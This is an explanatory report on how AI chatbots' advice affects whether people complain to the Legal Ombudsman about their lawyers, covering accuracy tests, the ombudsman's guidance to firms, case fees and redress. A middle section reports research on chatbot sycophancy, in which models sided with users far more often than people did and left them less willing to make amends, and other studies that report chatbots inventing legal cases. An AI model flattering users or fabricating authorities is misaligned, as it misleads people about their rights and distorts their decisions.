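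## Tests of the advice chatbots give

LeO hasn't seen the advice that AI gave the people in its survey. However, other researchers have marked chatbots' answers to consumer and legal questions, and psychologists have measured how it affects people when a chatbot takes their side. These studies weren't designed to test advice on complaints about lawyers, but they give some idea of how far to trust a chatbot that advises against complaining.

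### What a good answer needs

Suppose a man buys a house with a bedroom in the loft. When he tries to sell it eighteen months later, his buyer's surveyor finds that the loft conversion never had building regulations approval, the official sign-off that building work meets safety standards. The sale falls through, and he asks a chatbot whether to complain about the solicitor who handled his purchase.

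A good answer would separate the lost sale from the quality of the service, because LeO judges what the solicitor did. If the solicitor warned the client that the conversion had no approval and the client bought the house anyway, the service was probably fine. If the solicitor said nothing, it depends on whether the solicitor had reason to know about the conversion, because conveyancers work from documents and don't normally visit the property.

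The chatbot also has to get the procedure right. The man is probably still in time to complain, since he has only just learned of the problem, but he must complain to the firm first. LeO can look at his own solicitor's work, but not at the seller, who may have hidden the problem, or at the surveyor he hired before buying. An especially good answer would tell him to get advice before calling the council, because insurers often refuse to cover missing approvals once the council knows about them.

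Now suppose he types that his solicitor "didn't notice" the missing approval and that the seller's forms never mentioned a conversion. The chatbot might reasonably reply that the solicitor relied on those forms, that a surveyor was better placed to spot the problem, and that a complaint would probably fail. But he hasn't mentioned that, before buying, he emailed the solicitor the estate agent's brochure and asked if the loft bedroom had the right paperwork. The solicitor never answered. That email gives him a strong complaint, so the chatbot's advice is wrong even though it contains no legal errors.

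Other omissions can change the advice too. Each row of this table is a separate version of the story.

| Fact he leaves out | Likely advice without it | Better advice with it |
|---|---|---|
| He asked about the loft before buying and got no reply | Don't complain, because the solicitor could not have known | Complain to the firm |
| The solicitor's written report had warned him about the missing approval | Complain to the firm | Probably don't complain |
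| The firm rejected his complaint seven months ago and told him about LeO's six-month deadline | Complain to the firm | Go to LeO now and ask it to extend the deadline |

People often leave facts out of their questions. Michal Kuk and Jakub Harašta studied 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to a GPT-4-based tool for Czech law, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), the evidence review that the Nuffield Foundation commissioned. In 70.1% of the questions, people gave no facts about their situation. Many didn't need to, because 64.9% of the questions only sought legal information, such as how long a deadline is. The other 35.1% asked what to do. Based on these totals alone, anywhere from 15% to 100% of the questions asking what to do could have lacked such facts.

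A chatbot can make up for this by asking questions. In 2026 the consumer organisation Which? asked five AI tools how much a person could borrow for a mortgage. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for details including salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, at first asked only for salary. Salary is an obvious thing to ask about, but to find out about the unanswered email, a chatbot would have to ask what the man and his solicitor had said to each other about the loft.

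### Scores on consumer and legal questions

Which? ran a broader test in September 2025. It asked six tools 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts, including staff from its legal helpline, marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (such as clear warnings to seek professional advice). The 2026 test used similar criteria but had only 15 questions, all about personal finance, and used the free version of each tool.

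| Tool | September 2025, 40 questions | 2026, 15 money questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested |

The 2025 scores, which come from Which?'s press release, are marks out of 100, so 64% doesn't mean that 64% of the answers were right. The questions in 2026 were different, so the lower scores that year aren't evidence that the tools got worse. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said its own tests with ChatGPT's search switched on had given different results.

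Which? named the tools but not the model versions behind them. In its replies, OpenAI mentioned GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-5.5 in 2026, although free users might not have had the newest model. AI companies have since released better models, so the scores probably understate how well a chatbot would do today. The scores are more relevant to LeO's survey, which covered the previous 12 months and so mostly reflects advice from models about as old as those Which? tested.

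Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes errors from the 2025 test that could discourage people from complaining and others that could encourage them. All the tools suggested that passengers could claim for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault. In fact the airline has to prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the disruption, and may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have done more. Which?'s experts thought these answers favoured airlines too much, and a passenger who believed them might drop a valid claim. Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI also told people that they could leave any slow broadband contract without a penalty, which is true only of providers that have signed up to a voluntary code. That mistake would encourage complaints that are bound to fail. The published examples are too few to show which kind of error is more common.

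The tools' answers to legal questions often missed differences between the nations of the UK. This matters for complaints about lawyers because LeO covers only England and Wales, and Scotland has its own complaints body and rules.

Older tests on English law gave much worse results. Sargeant reports that, in a 2024 study, Francine Ryan and Liz Hardie put questions from a free legal clinic to ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing Chat and Google Bard. Only 13% of the first answers were correct. Another 42% were too general to be useful, 25% were wrong in law, and 21% relied on the wrong country's law, usually that of the United States. The marking was strict, since an answer had to be complete and clear to a non-lawyer without follow-up questions. Companies have since replaced all four models, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to chatbots in 2026. The kinds of mistake still matter, because some answers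 left out time limits, and a client who misses a deadline may lose the complaint.

Accuracy can also vary with the person asking. In a 2021 study that Sargeant describes, Meladel Mistica and colleagues tested a tool that Justice Connect, an Australian charity, used to send requests for free legal help to the right team. The tool's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong labels and missed cases, was 0.671 overall but only 0.540 on requests from older people. The kinds of legal problem older people had did not explain the gap. The tool was much simpler than a modern chatbot and didn't advise anyone whether to act, but nobody has checked whether today's chatbots give older clients as good advice about complaining as they give others.

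Specialised tools may be more reliable. People's Law School, a charity in British Columbia, runs a legal chatbot called Beagle+, which is based on ChatGPT and draws its answers from material the charity keeps up to date. According to its developers, Beagle+ was about 70% accurate on 42 difficult questions before launch and more than 99% accurate on 5,300 later conversations that lawyers reviewed. Some of that improvement may come from the change of test, since real conversations are probably easier than questions chosen to be hard. The Alaskan courts tested a probate chatbot on 91 questions, then cut the list to 16 because human review took too much work. LeO's rules are short compared with the whole of civil law, so a chatbot that only explained how to complain about a lawyer should be easier to check than either of these.

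### How often "do not complain" would be right

Even with a perfect measure of a chatbot's accuracy, we could not say how often its advice against complaining was right without knowing how many of the people who ask have good complaints. Suppose a chatbot gives the right advice to 80% of people with good complaints and 80% of people with weak ones (an invented figure). Out of 100 people who ask:

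| People with good complaints | Rightly told not to complain | Wrongly told not to complain | Chance that "do not complain" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 56 | 6 | 90% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 72 | 22 | 14 | 61% |

The last row is based on LeO's 72% rate of poor service in investigated complaints, which is probably too high for people who are still deciding whether to complain. If that rate did apply to them, nearly two in five of the people this fairly accurate chatbot turned away would have had a good complaint.

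The chatbot could also do better on one kind of complaint than the other. If it recognised 95% of good complaints but only 60% of weak ones, and half the people asking had good complaints, its advice not to complain would be right 92% of the time. It would also send more weak complaints to law firms, which might be acceptable to a developer who wanted to protect clients but not to a law firm.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

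Research on sycophancy suggests that chatbots would encourage complaints. The most thorough study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had released two of its three experiments on people in a 2025 preprint with the same title.

The researchers first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Across three sets of messages, the models approved of what the user had done or proposed to do 49% more often than people did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

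They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models did, and another not to endorse them. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, such as by apologising.

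| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Each figure is the difference between people who got the flattering reply and people who got the critical one. The live chat was closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects, but people who talked to the flattering chatbot still felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that the reply came from AI made a significant difference to these ratings.

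The experiments had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves, and we can't tell how either group would have felt without a chatbot. The researchers mostly measured intentions. However, they also did an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, in which 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

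If the same thing happened to unhappy clients, a chatbot would make them more certain that the solicitor was wrong and less willing to settle. In November 2026 the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory published a report in which Natalie Byrom applies this argument to the family courts. According to Hilborne, Byrom warns that AI tools risk turning "good-faith litigants into intransigent ones" and may affirm domestic abusers while helping them produce convincing court documents. She adds that people who get bad advice from a general chatbot before going to court have no redress, because legal services regulation doesn't cover it.

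Byrom's warning is plausible, since separating couples have many disputes in which a chatbot could take sides. But her evidence that using these tools "even once" can distort judgment matches what Cheng and colleagues found, so it may not be independent of their study. Cheng and colleagues also didn't test litigants.

### Why a flattering chatbot might still put people off

In LeO's survey, more people said that AI had put them off complaining than said it had encouraged them. Research on sycophancy would not lead us to expect this. Several explanations could reconcile the two, but nobody has tested any of them on complaints.

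One possibility is that chatbots do agree with their users, but many of those users want to give up. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments asked whether they had behaved well, whereas unhappy clients are deciding whether to do something slow and unpleasant. If 60 out of 100 people lean towards dropping the matter and 40 towards complaining, and the chatbot backs four in five of each group, it would advise 48 people not to complain and 32 to go ahead, almost exactly the percentages in LeO's survey. Even a balanced answer might have this effect, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

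Chatbots might also lean towards caution whatever the facts. Sargeant describes a 2026 study of American criminal cases by Rory Pulvino and colleagues, in which ChatGPT consistently recommended prosecution, even where the evidence was weak or the police had broken constitutional rules. It did so 6.6 percentage points more often when asked from the prosecutor's point of view, and less often when asked from the defence's, though it still tended to recommend prosecution. Chatbots might similarly tend to advise people to avoid formal disputes. But Laughlin was surprised by how rarely the tools advised people with legal or financial questions to consult a professional, so they aren't cautious in every way.

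Chatbots may also put people off complaining by giving them accurate information. A client who learns how small most awards are may decide not to bother, even if the chatbot agrees that the solicitor behaved badly. The same answer can be both sycophantic and discouraging, as in "You have every right to be angry, but a complaint probably won't get you what you want."

### Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

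Sargeant describes a small 2024 study in which Margaret Hagan asked 15 American adults to use Google Bard to deal with a fictional eviction notice. Bard's answers included invented cases and organisations in the wrong area, but the participants didn't notice. Their average trust in the tool rose from 2.7 out of 6 beforehand to 4.2 afterwards, and they largely ignored or resisted warnings about relying on it for legal advice.

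Seven of the 15 people treated the answer as a starting point and planned to check it elsewhere. Four wanted a definite answer and sometimes used details without checking them, and two would have sent the output straight to the landlord. The sample is too small to estimate how common each habit is. There was also no comparison group, so trust might have risen just as much after reading a well-written leaflet. It makes sense that people who don't know the law can't easily spot legal mistakes, and newer chatbots that make fewer mistakes may give people less reason to check.

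In a September 2025 Which? survey of 4,189 UK adults, 47% of those who used AI to search the web trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did 65% of frequent users. In the Uswitch survey that Rose covered, nearly a quarter of people who had asked AI for advice said it had been wrong and had caused them a real problem.

That last figure probably misses most of the people whom AI wrongly talked out of complaining. A client whom a chatbot wrongly encourages to complain will eventually hear from the firm or LeO that she has no case. One who is wrongly discouraged hears nothing more and may always believe the advice was good, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find this kind of mistake.

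### An experiment on the exact question

There seems to be no UK study of what happens to people who ask a chatbot whether to complain about their lawyer. Sargeant's review, dated July 2026, found no research on how people were affected when AI triaged, advised on or decided their cases in a UK justice setting. She looked across administrative, civil and family justice, though a review can miss studies. According to Jones, only seven of the 45 tools Sargeant mapped had any public evaluation data, and the evaluations mostly measured things like staff time saved.

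Caddy is an AI assistant that drafts answers for Citizens Advice advisers. Its developers ran a randomised trial in which either Caddy or a human supervisor handled each adviser's query. They have published only selected results, which cover the advisers' experience but not whether the people they advised were any better off. But the trial shows that running an experiment inside a busy advice service is practical.

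Testing the advice would be easier still, because it wouldn't need real clients. LeO could take 200 closed complaints, 100 in which it found poor service and 100 in which it did not, and remove anything that identified the people involved. Researchers would rewrite each one as a message a client might type, using JUSTICE's collection of real conversations as a guide to style. They would make one version with all the important facts and another without the most important fact, which they would supply only if the chatbot asked for it. Each version would have three endings, in which the client wanted to complain, wanted to drop the matter, or had no preference.

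That makes 1,200 messages, or 6,000 conversations with five chatbots. Experienced complaint handlers, who would not know how LeO had decided each case, would record whether the chatbot advised complaining, advised against it, suggested something else first or gave no clear advice. The most important result would be how often a chatbot advised against complaints that LeO had upheld. If that happened in 20 of the 100, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

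The same data would help distinguish between the explanations for LeO's finding. An overcautious chatbot would advise against good and weak complaints alike, while one that gave accurate information would mostly advise against the weak ones. A chatbot that was just agreeing with people would change its advice when the ending of the message changed, even though the facts stayed the same.

Complaints that reach an investigation aren't typical of all grievances, so the researchers should add some that LeO turned away for being late or outside its remit. They should also give a sample of the messages to human advisers for comparison. A chatbot that wrongly discouraged 20% of good complaints would serve clients worse than advisers who wrongly discouraged 5%, but better than advisers who wrongly discouraged 30%.

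## How ombudsmen, regulators and law firms have responded

Nobody has properly tested how well chatbots advise people on whether to complain about a lawyer, but the Legal Ombudsman, regulators and law firms have still had to respond to AI. Most of their measures deal with complaints that people have already decided to make, and do much less for clients whom a chatbot has put off complaining.

### LeO's guidance to law firms

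On 29 July 2026, two months before its research came out, the Legal Ombudsman published guidance for firms on long and AI-assisted complaints. It tells them to read the whole complaint first, but their reply doesn't always have to be long. If the client asks for something the firm is willing to do, the firm can do it, check that this settles the matter, and record the agreement in writing.

If the firm has to investigate, LeO normally expects it to answer each allegation in turn, but the firm may group a very long list if it can do so fairly. In LeO's example, a client called Mrs D sends a 35-page complaint with 45 allegations, and wants all her fees waived plus compensation. (LeO does not say whether she used AI.) The firm writes to her proposing three headings: how long the work took, how well the firm communicated, and how much it charged. It then answers her in ten pages. Mrs D goes to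 LeO, which dismisses her complaint because the firm has already made a reasonable offer. LeO also waives its case fee.

Grouping points could hide a serious allegation among trivial ones. If a chatbot turned our flat buyer's grievance into 45 points, the missing registration might be number 31, and a hurried firm could file it under "delay" without checking who owns the flat. LeO tries to prevent this by telling firms to show clients that they have considered every issue.

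Another example concerns tone. A firm is surprised to get a hostile letter from Mr F, who has been a genial client and paid his bills on time. The letter cites five parts of the regulator's code of conduct and three court cases, two of which don't exist. The firm rings him rather than sending a hostile reply, says it is sorry he is unhappy and asks to talk about it. Mr F turns out to be as mild as ever and settles for an apology and a reduction in his last bill. The firm spends about an hour resolving the complaint.

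LeO compares the AI tool to a friend who helps someone write a letter. A firm gains nothing by arguing with the friend, because it has to satisfy the client. This is sensible, although we can't tell from one success story how often a phone call works. Some clients write because they find phone calls difficult or don't want their solicitor to change their minds, so firms could ask clients whether they would prefer to talk or email.

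AI-drafted complaints may also include a data subject access request, a legal demand for a copy of the personal information an organisation holds about someone. The firm normally has one month to answer the request and eight weeks to answer the complaint. LeO suggests asking clients whether they meant to make the request, since the chatbot may have added it. New Law Journal reports a spike in these requests, along with complaints of "three and four pages". If long complaints are usually that length, Mrs D's 35 pages are an extreme case.

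Today's Conveyancer's *AI super complaints managing client expectations getting harder* advises firms to send clients regular updates and ask them how they feel about the process. This is meant to prevent complaints, but it might also help clients whom a chatbot would otherwise talk out of complaining, because the firm would hear about the problem without a complaint. Clients who don't trust their solicitor may still say everything is fine.

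### Advice for people who use AI

The Scottish Legal Complaints Commission, which handles complaints about lawyers, publishes four prompts that people can paste into a chatbot. One turns a list of problems into clear sentences, and another puts events in date order. A third separates the points in a complaint already sent to the lawyer. The last rewrites a draft in plain, polite English and adds a closing paragraph on how the client wants the complaint resolved.

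All four prompts tell the AI to use only the facts the client provides, and three also forbid legal arguments. The commission advises people to write "[the lawyer]" instead of a name and to check that the result reflects what happened to them. These instructions address unsupported legal references and missing requests for a remedy, two of the faults LeO found in its files. The commission has not published any test of whether people who use the prompts send better complaints.

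But the prompts only help people write a complaint. They start from statements such as "I want to complain about my lawyer", and none is for finding out whether the client has a good reason to complain. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, which covers bodies such as councils and the health service, also concentrates on drafting. Its page *Using AI* (2026) warns that AI can change the focus of a complaint or add legal language that doesn't apply in Scotland. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, Lipson likewise tells consumers complaining about banks and insurers to check the facts before sending anything.

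The Legal Ombudsman (LeO) has a factsheet on the subject, *AI and Complaints: A Consumer Guide*, listed on its website. Its general guide, *How to complain about a Legal Service Provider* (2026), covers AI in two sentences. It advises that AI can help people organise their thoughts, but that they should not rely on it completely because the lawyer needs to hear their own words.

The rest of the general guide is more useful than the Scottish prompts to someone who hasn't decided whether to complain. It asks clients to consider what was within the lawyer's control and how the lawyer's actions caused any loss. It warns that large awards for poor service are rare, and says LeO can generally look at a problem within a year of the client realising it existed. Reading the guide first would help a client such as our flat buyer spot the mistake if a chatbot missed this rule and told her she was too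 late. However, the guide has no specific advice on what to do when an AI tool recommends giving up.

LeO could also offer a prompt for that stage. It might have the chatbot ask about missing facts before giving an opinion, check the time limits on LeO's website, and avoid assuming that the client wants either to complain or to drop the matter. LeO might reasonably hesitate, because it has to stay neutral, cannot give legal advice, and would be blamed by some people for whatever the chatbot said next, but people are already asking chatbots the question, usually with a worse prompt.

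### The Law Society's criticism

LeO's guidance to firms is part of its Model Complaints Resolution Procedure, a voluntary template for handling first-tier complaints. Under the draft that Legal Futures describes, a firm has five working days to acknowledge a complaint and a further ten days to try early resolution by settling directly with the client. If that fails, the firm investigates fully. The whole process can take up to eight weeks.

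The Law Society thinks AI-assisted complaints are harder to resolve early and told LeO that existing approaches might not suit them. It asked for guidance on complaints that "may often border on the vexatious" and suggested that LeO may also have to change its own approach.

LeO has since provided guidance, but it largely says that early resolution still works if the firm talks to the client. The Law Society could reply that Mr F was unusually easy to satisfy. To settle this, LeO would need to know how often firms resolve AI-assisted complaints early, compared with similar complaints written without AI.

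Firms piloting the model procedure handled 631 complaints. They resolved 57% of them (about 360) early, in an average of seven days, and only 3% (about 19) went on to LeO. The results are encouraging, but Legal Futures gives no separate figures for AI-assisted complaints, and there was apparently no comparison with similar firms using their ordinary procedures.

The 3% may also be too low. The pilot lasted three months, but a firm can take eight weeks to answer a complaint and the client then has up to six months to go to LeO, so some clients may have escalated their complaints after the pilot ended. Others may have given up, and the pilot collected no feedback from consumers that could show how many.

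Only ten providers took part, and the Law Society criticised LeO for not describing their size or type. Some were probably large, since they averaged 63 complaints each in three months, far more than a sole practitioner would expect. The society is right that this is weak evidence for a procedure meant for every provider in LeO's remit. It also worries that small firms would struggle with the deadlines and paperwork, and points out that the firms most likely to adopt a voluntary procedure already handle complaints well.

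LeO puts more of the blame on the profession because it thinks poor service ultimately drives complaints. Firms had unreasonably handled 46% of investigated complaints in 2025/26, the same share that Today's Wills & Probate's *Understanding complaints and early resolution opportunities* gives for 2023/24. Since firms were already handling nearly half of these complaints badly before the recent surge, AI-written letters can't be the main reason for the poor handling.

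The Law Society may still be right about the extra work, because a firm can give poor service and then receive a complaint that takes hours to decipher. The firm can partly remedy both problems by contacting the client early, preferably before the client complains.

Neither the Law Society nor the main consumer bodies seem to have commented publicly on LeO's October finding. This is unsurprising for the Law Society, since firms never see the complaints that AI discourages clients from making.

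### Should firms pay more?

The disagreement about what drives complaints matters more now that the OLC plans to replace LeO's flat £400 case fee with one that rises as a complaint goes on. The change still needs some approvals.

| Stage at which the complaint ends | Planned fee | Average cost to LeO |
|---|---|---|
| Early resolution | £200 | about £500 |
| Investigation | £750 | about £2,000 |
| Ombudsman's final decision | £1,500 | not given |

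A firm will pay nothing if it took all reasonable steps to resolve the complaint first and LeO dismisses the complaint or resolves it in the firm's favour. A firm that failed to send the client a final response within eight weeks will usually owe another £400. Rose reports that, after objections, the OLC agreed to consider whether circumstances had made it impossible to respond in that time. Under these rules, case fees would fund about 20% of LeO's budget instead of about 5%, and the levy on all lawyers could fall by up to 10%.

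*LeO's planned case fees risk being seen "as punitive tool"* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the Law Society calls the fees excessive. The Society accepted £600 as reasonable in 2025 but thinks LeO has not justified the new fees of £200 and £750. LeO could explain its figures better, but each fee is only about 40% of the average cost of a case at the stage when it is charged, so other lawyers would still be subsidising the firms that attract complaints.

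The society also fears that firms will settle weak complaints because settling is cheaper than defending them. Suppose a firm pays a £200 fee to settle at early resolution. If it fights instead and the case ends after an investigation, it pays £750 for losing and nothing for winning. Counting only these fees, fighting is cheaper if the chance of having to pay is below 200/750, or about 27%. If the case would go to a final decision, where the fee is £1,500, the threshold is 200/1,500, or about 13%.

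So the fee alone gives a firm no reason to settle a complaint it is almost certain to win. But a firm that provided good service can still owe the fee if it handled the complaint poorly, which makes winning less certain. A firm might also sensibly pay a client £300 to save its staff from reading 200 pages of argument she wrote with a chatbot's help, even if LeO charged no fee.

Philip Liptrot of Thompsons Solicitors makes a similar objection in Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman fee reforms risk widening the justice gap* (2026). He argues that rising complaint numbers don't prove that service is getting worse, because AI and greater awareness also contribute to the rise. He also argues that firms should not pay merely because a complaint has moved through the process. He wants LeO to publish an assessment of how the fees would affect firms' behaviour and access to justice, and warns that personal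 injury firms might stop taking some small or risky cases.

If the fees do encourage settlements, the benefit will go to people who complain. A firm might pay a client a few hundred pounds to drop a weak complaint, while a client who drops a good one on a chatbot's advice gets nothing. The fees would therefore increase the amount clients lose when they are wrongly discouraged from complaining.

### LeO's own use of AI

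Liptrot also proposes automated triage with human oversight to identify incomplete or misdirected complaints sooner. The Legal Ombudsman has already begun to automate its intake. *An update on LeO's digital transformation strategy* (2026), a January 2026 board paper, reports that automated triage using data from the redesigned complaint form helped clear backlogs and reduced manual work.

The Legal Ombudsman (LeO) set out wider plans in *LeO's strategic approach to digital technology and AI* (2025), including tools to draft case decisions, sort emails and search internal guidance. A senior barrister had confirmed that its approach to AI complied with the Legal Services Act. LeO also planned a tool to collect and organise evidence, the stage at which more than 40% of live in-depth investigations were stuck at any time. It cancelled that project after its budget was approved late, and instead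 built a small trial version for one part of the job.

LeO uses its AI drafting tool only in the team that handles complaints about its own service. According to the January paper, it plans to trial AI-supported decision drafting in 2026/27, with staff reviewing the output. That review will be important because LeO has no appeal stage. If an AI draft left out an unanswered email that proved a client's complaint, and neither the investigator nor the ombudsman noticed, the client would have few ways to get the decision corrected.

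Still, LeO's triage is very different from a client asking a chatbot at home. It deals with an existing complaint under published rules and leaves a record that somebody can check, and LeO is accountable for the result. When a private chatbot advises someone to give up, there is usually no complaint or independent check, and neither LeO nor the firm knows it happened.

The Legal Ombudsman's (LeO's) January paper includes a plan to make its website easier for AI engines to read, so that information about the service is accurate and easy to find. The work involves page structure and labels, but it may help undecided clients more than anything else LeO has planned. A chatbot that finds the correct page on time limits is less likely to put a client off complaining. LeO could test the change by asking several chatbots the same 50 questions before and after it.

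The Energy and Water Ombudsman of South Australia has gone further with its complaint form. Its *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* explains that AI asks complainants follow-up questions when their account is unclear. Such questions might reveal that a client had emailed her solicitor about a problem and received no answer. But they would not reach anyone who had given up before opening the form.

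Crichton, director of public policy at the Scottish commission, takes a cautious view on its behalf in *Complaints in the age of AI*. She wants AI to handle routine tasks and people to provide empathy and make complex decisions. She also admits that AI wrote her opening paragraph, and finds it unnerving that she could easily have written it herself.

### Redress for bad advice from a chatbot

Consumers want somebody to be responsible when AI gets things wrong. The Legal Services Board commissioned a survey of 1,000 adults in England and Wales. Its *AI in Legal Services* (2026) lists five protections that people regard as essential, including redress for harm, a minimum guarantee of accuracy and some human oversight. Today's Conveyancer reports that 89% expected AI legal tools to have a complaints process.

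The rules fall well short of those expectations. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* summarises a second study, which found that standards written specifically for consumer-facing AI legal tools are "almost entirely absent". Of the broader standards that exist, 58% are unenforceable guidance. Protection is weakest in identifying vulnerable people, directing users to specialist help and giving them a way to complain.

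The board has joined the government's AI Growth Lab, where companies will test legal products under supervision before selling them. That could improve specialist tools, but people with legal problems often use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. These are already on the market, and their makers don't sell them as legal advisers. New standards would have to cover general chatbots to help most of the people in LeO's survey.

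*Agentic AI could become "default doorway" into justice system* (Hilborne, 2026) covers a Law Society report on AI agents, in which researchers warn that commercial AI could become a new gatekeeper to justice, shaped by private incentives that users can't see. The warning is a forecast, based on a review of developments in four countries and interviews with 30 people. A chatbot that talks someone out of a sound complaint would already be acting as a gatekeeper in a small way, whatever the company's motives.

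Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells our flat buyer that her time to complain has run out, and she drops her complaint. LeO can't order the chatbot's developer to compensate her, because LeO's scheme covers only legal service providers. If a regulated law firm had given her the same advice, with or without AI, she could have complained to the firm and then to LeO. General consumer and data protection law might help her against the developer, but the Legal Services Board notes that Parliament did not design those laws for this problem. She would also have to show that the advice caused her loss, which would rarely be worth the trouble over a few hundred pounds.

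Her best hope is to revive the complaint against her solicitor. If she discovers the mistake within a year of learning about the missing registration, she can still complain to the firm and then to LeO. After that, she would need an ombudsman to extend the time limit, and could offer the saved conversation as evidence of why she was late. She might also be able to sue the solicitor for negligence, which has separate and often longer time limits but is riskier and more expensive. LeO could make her position clearer by publishing how it will treat people who missed a deadline because a chatbot misinformed them.
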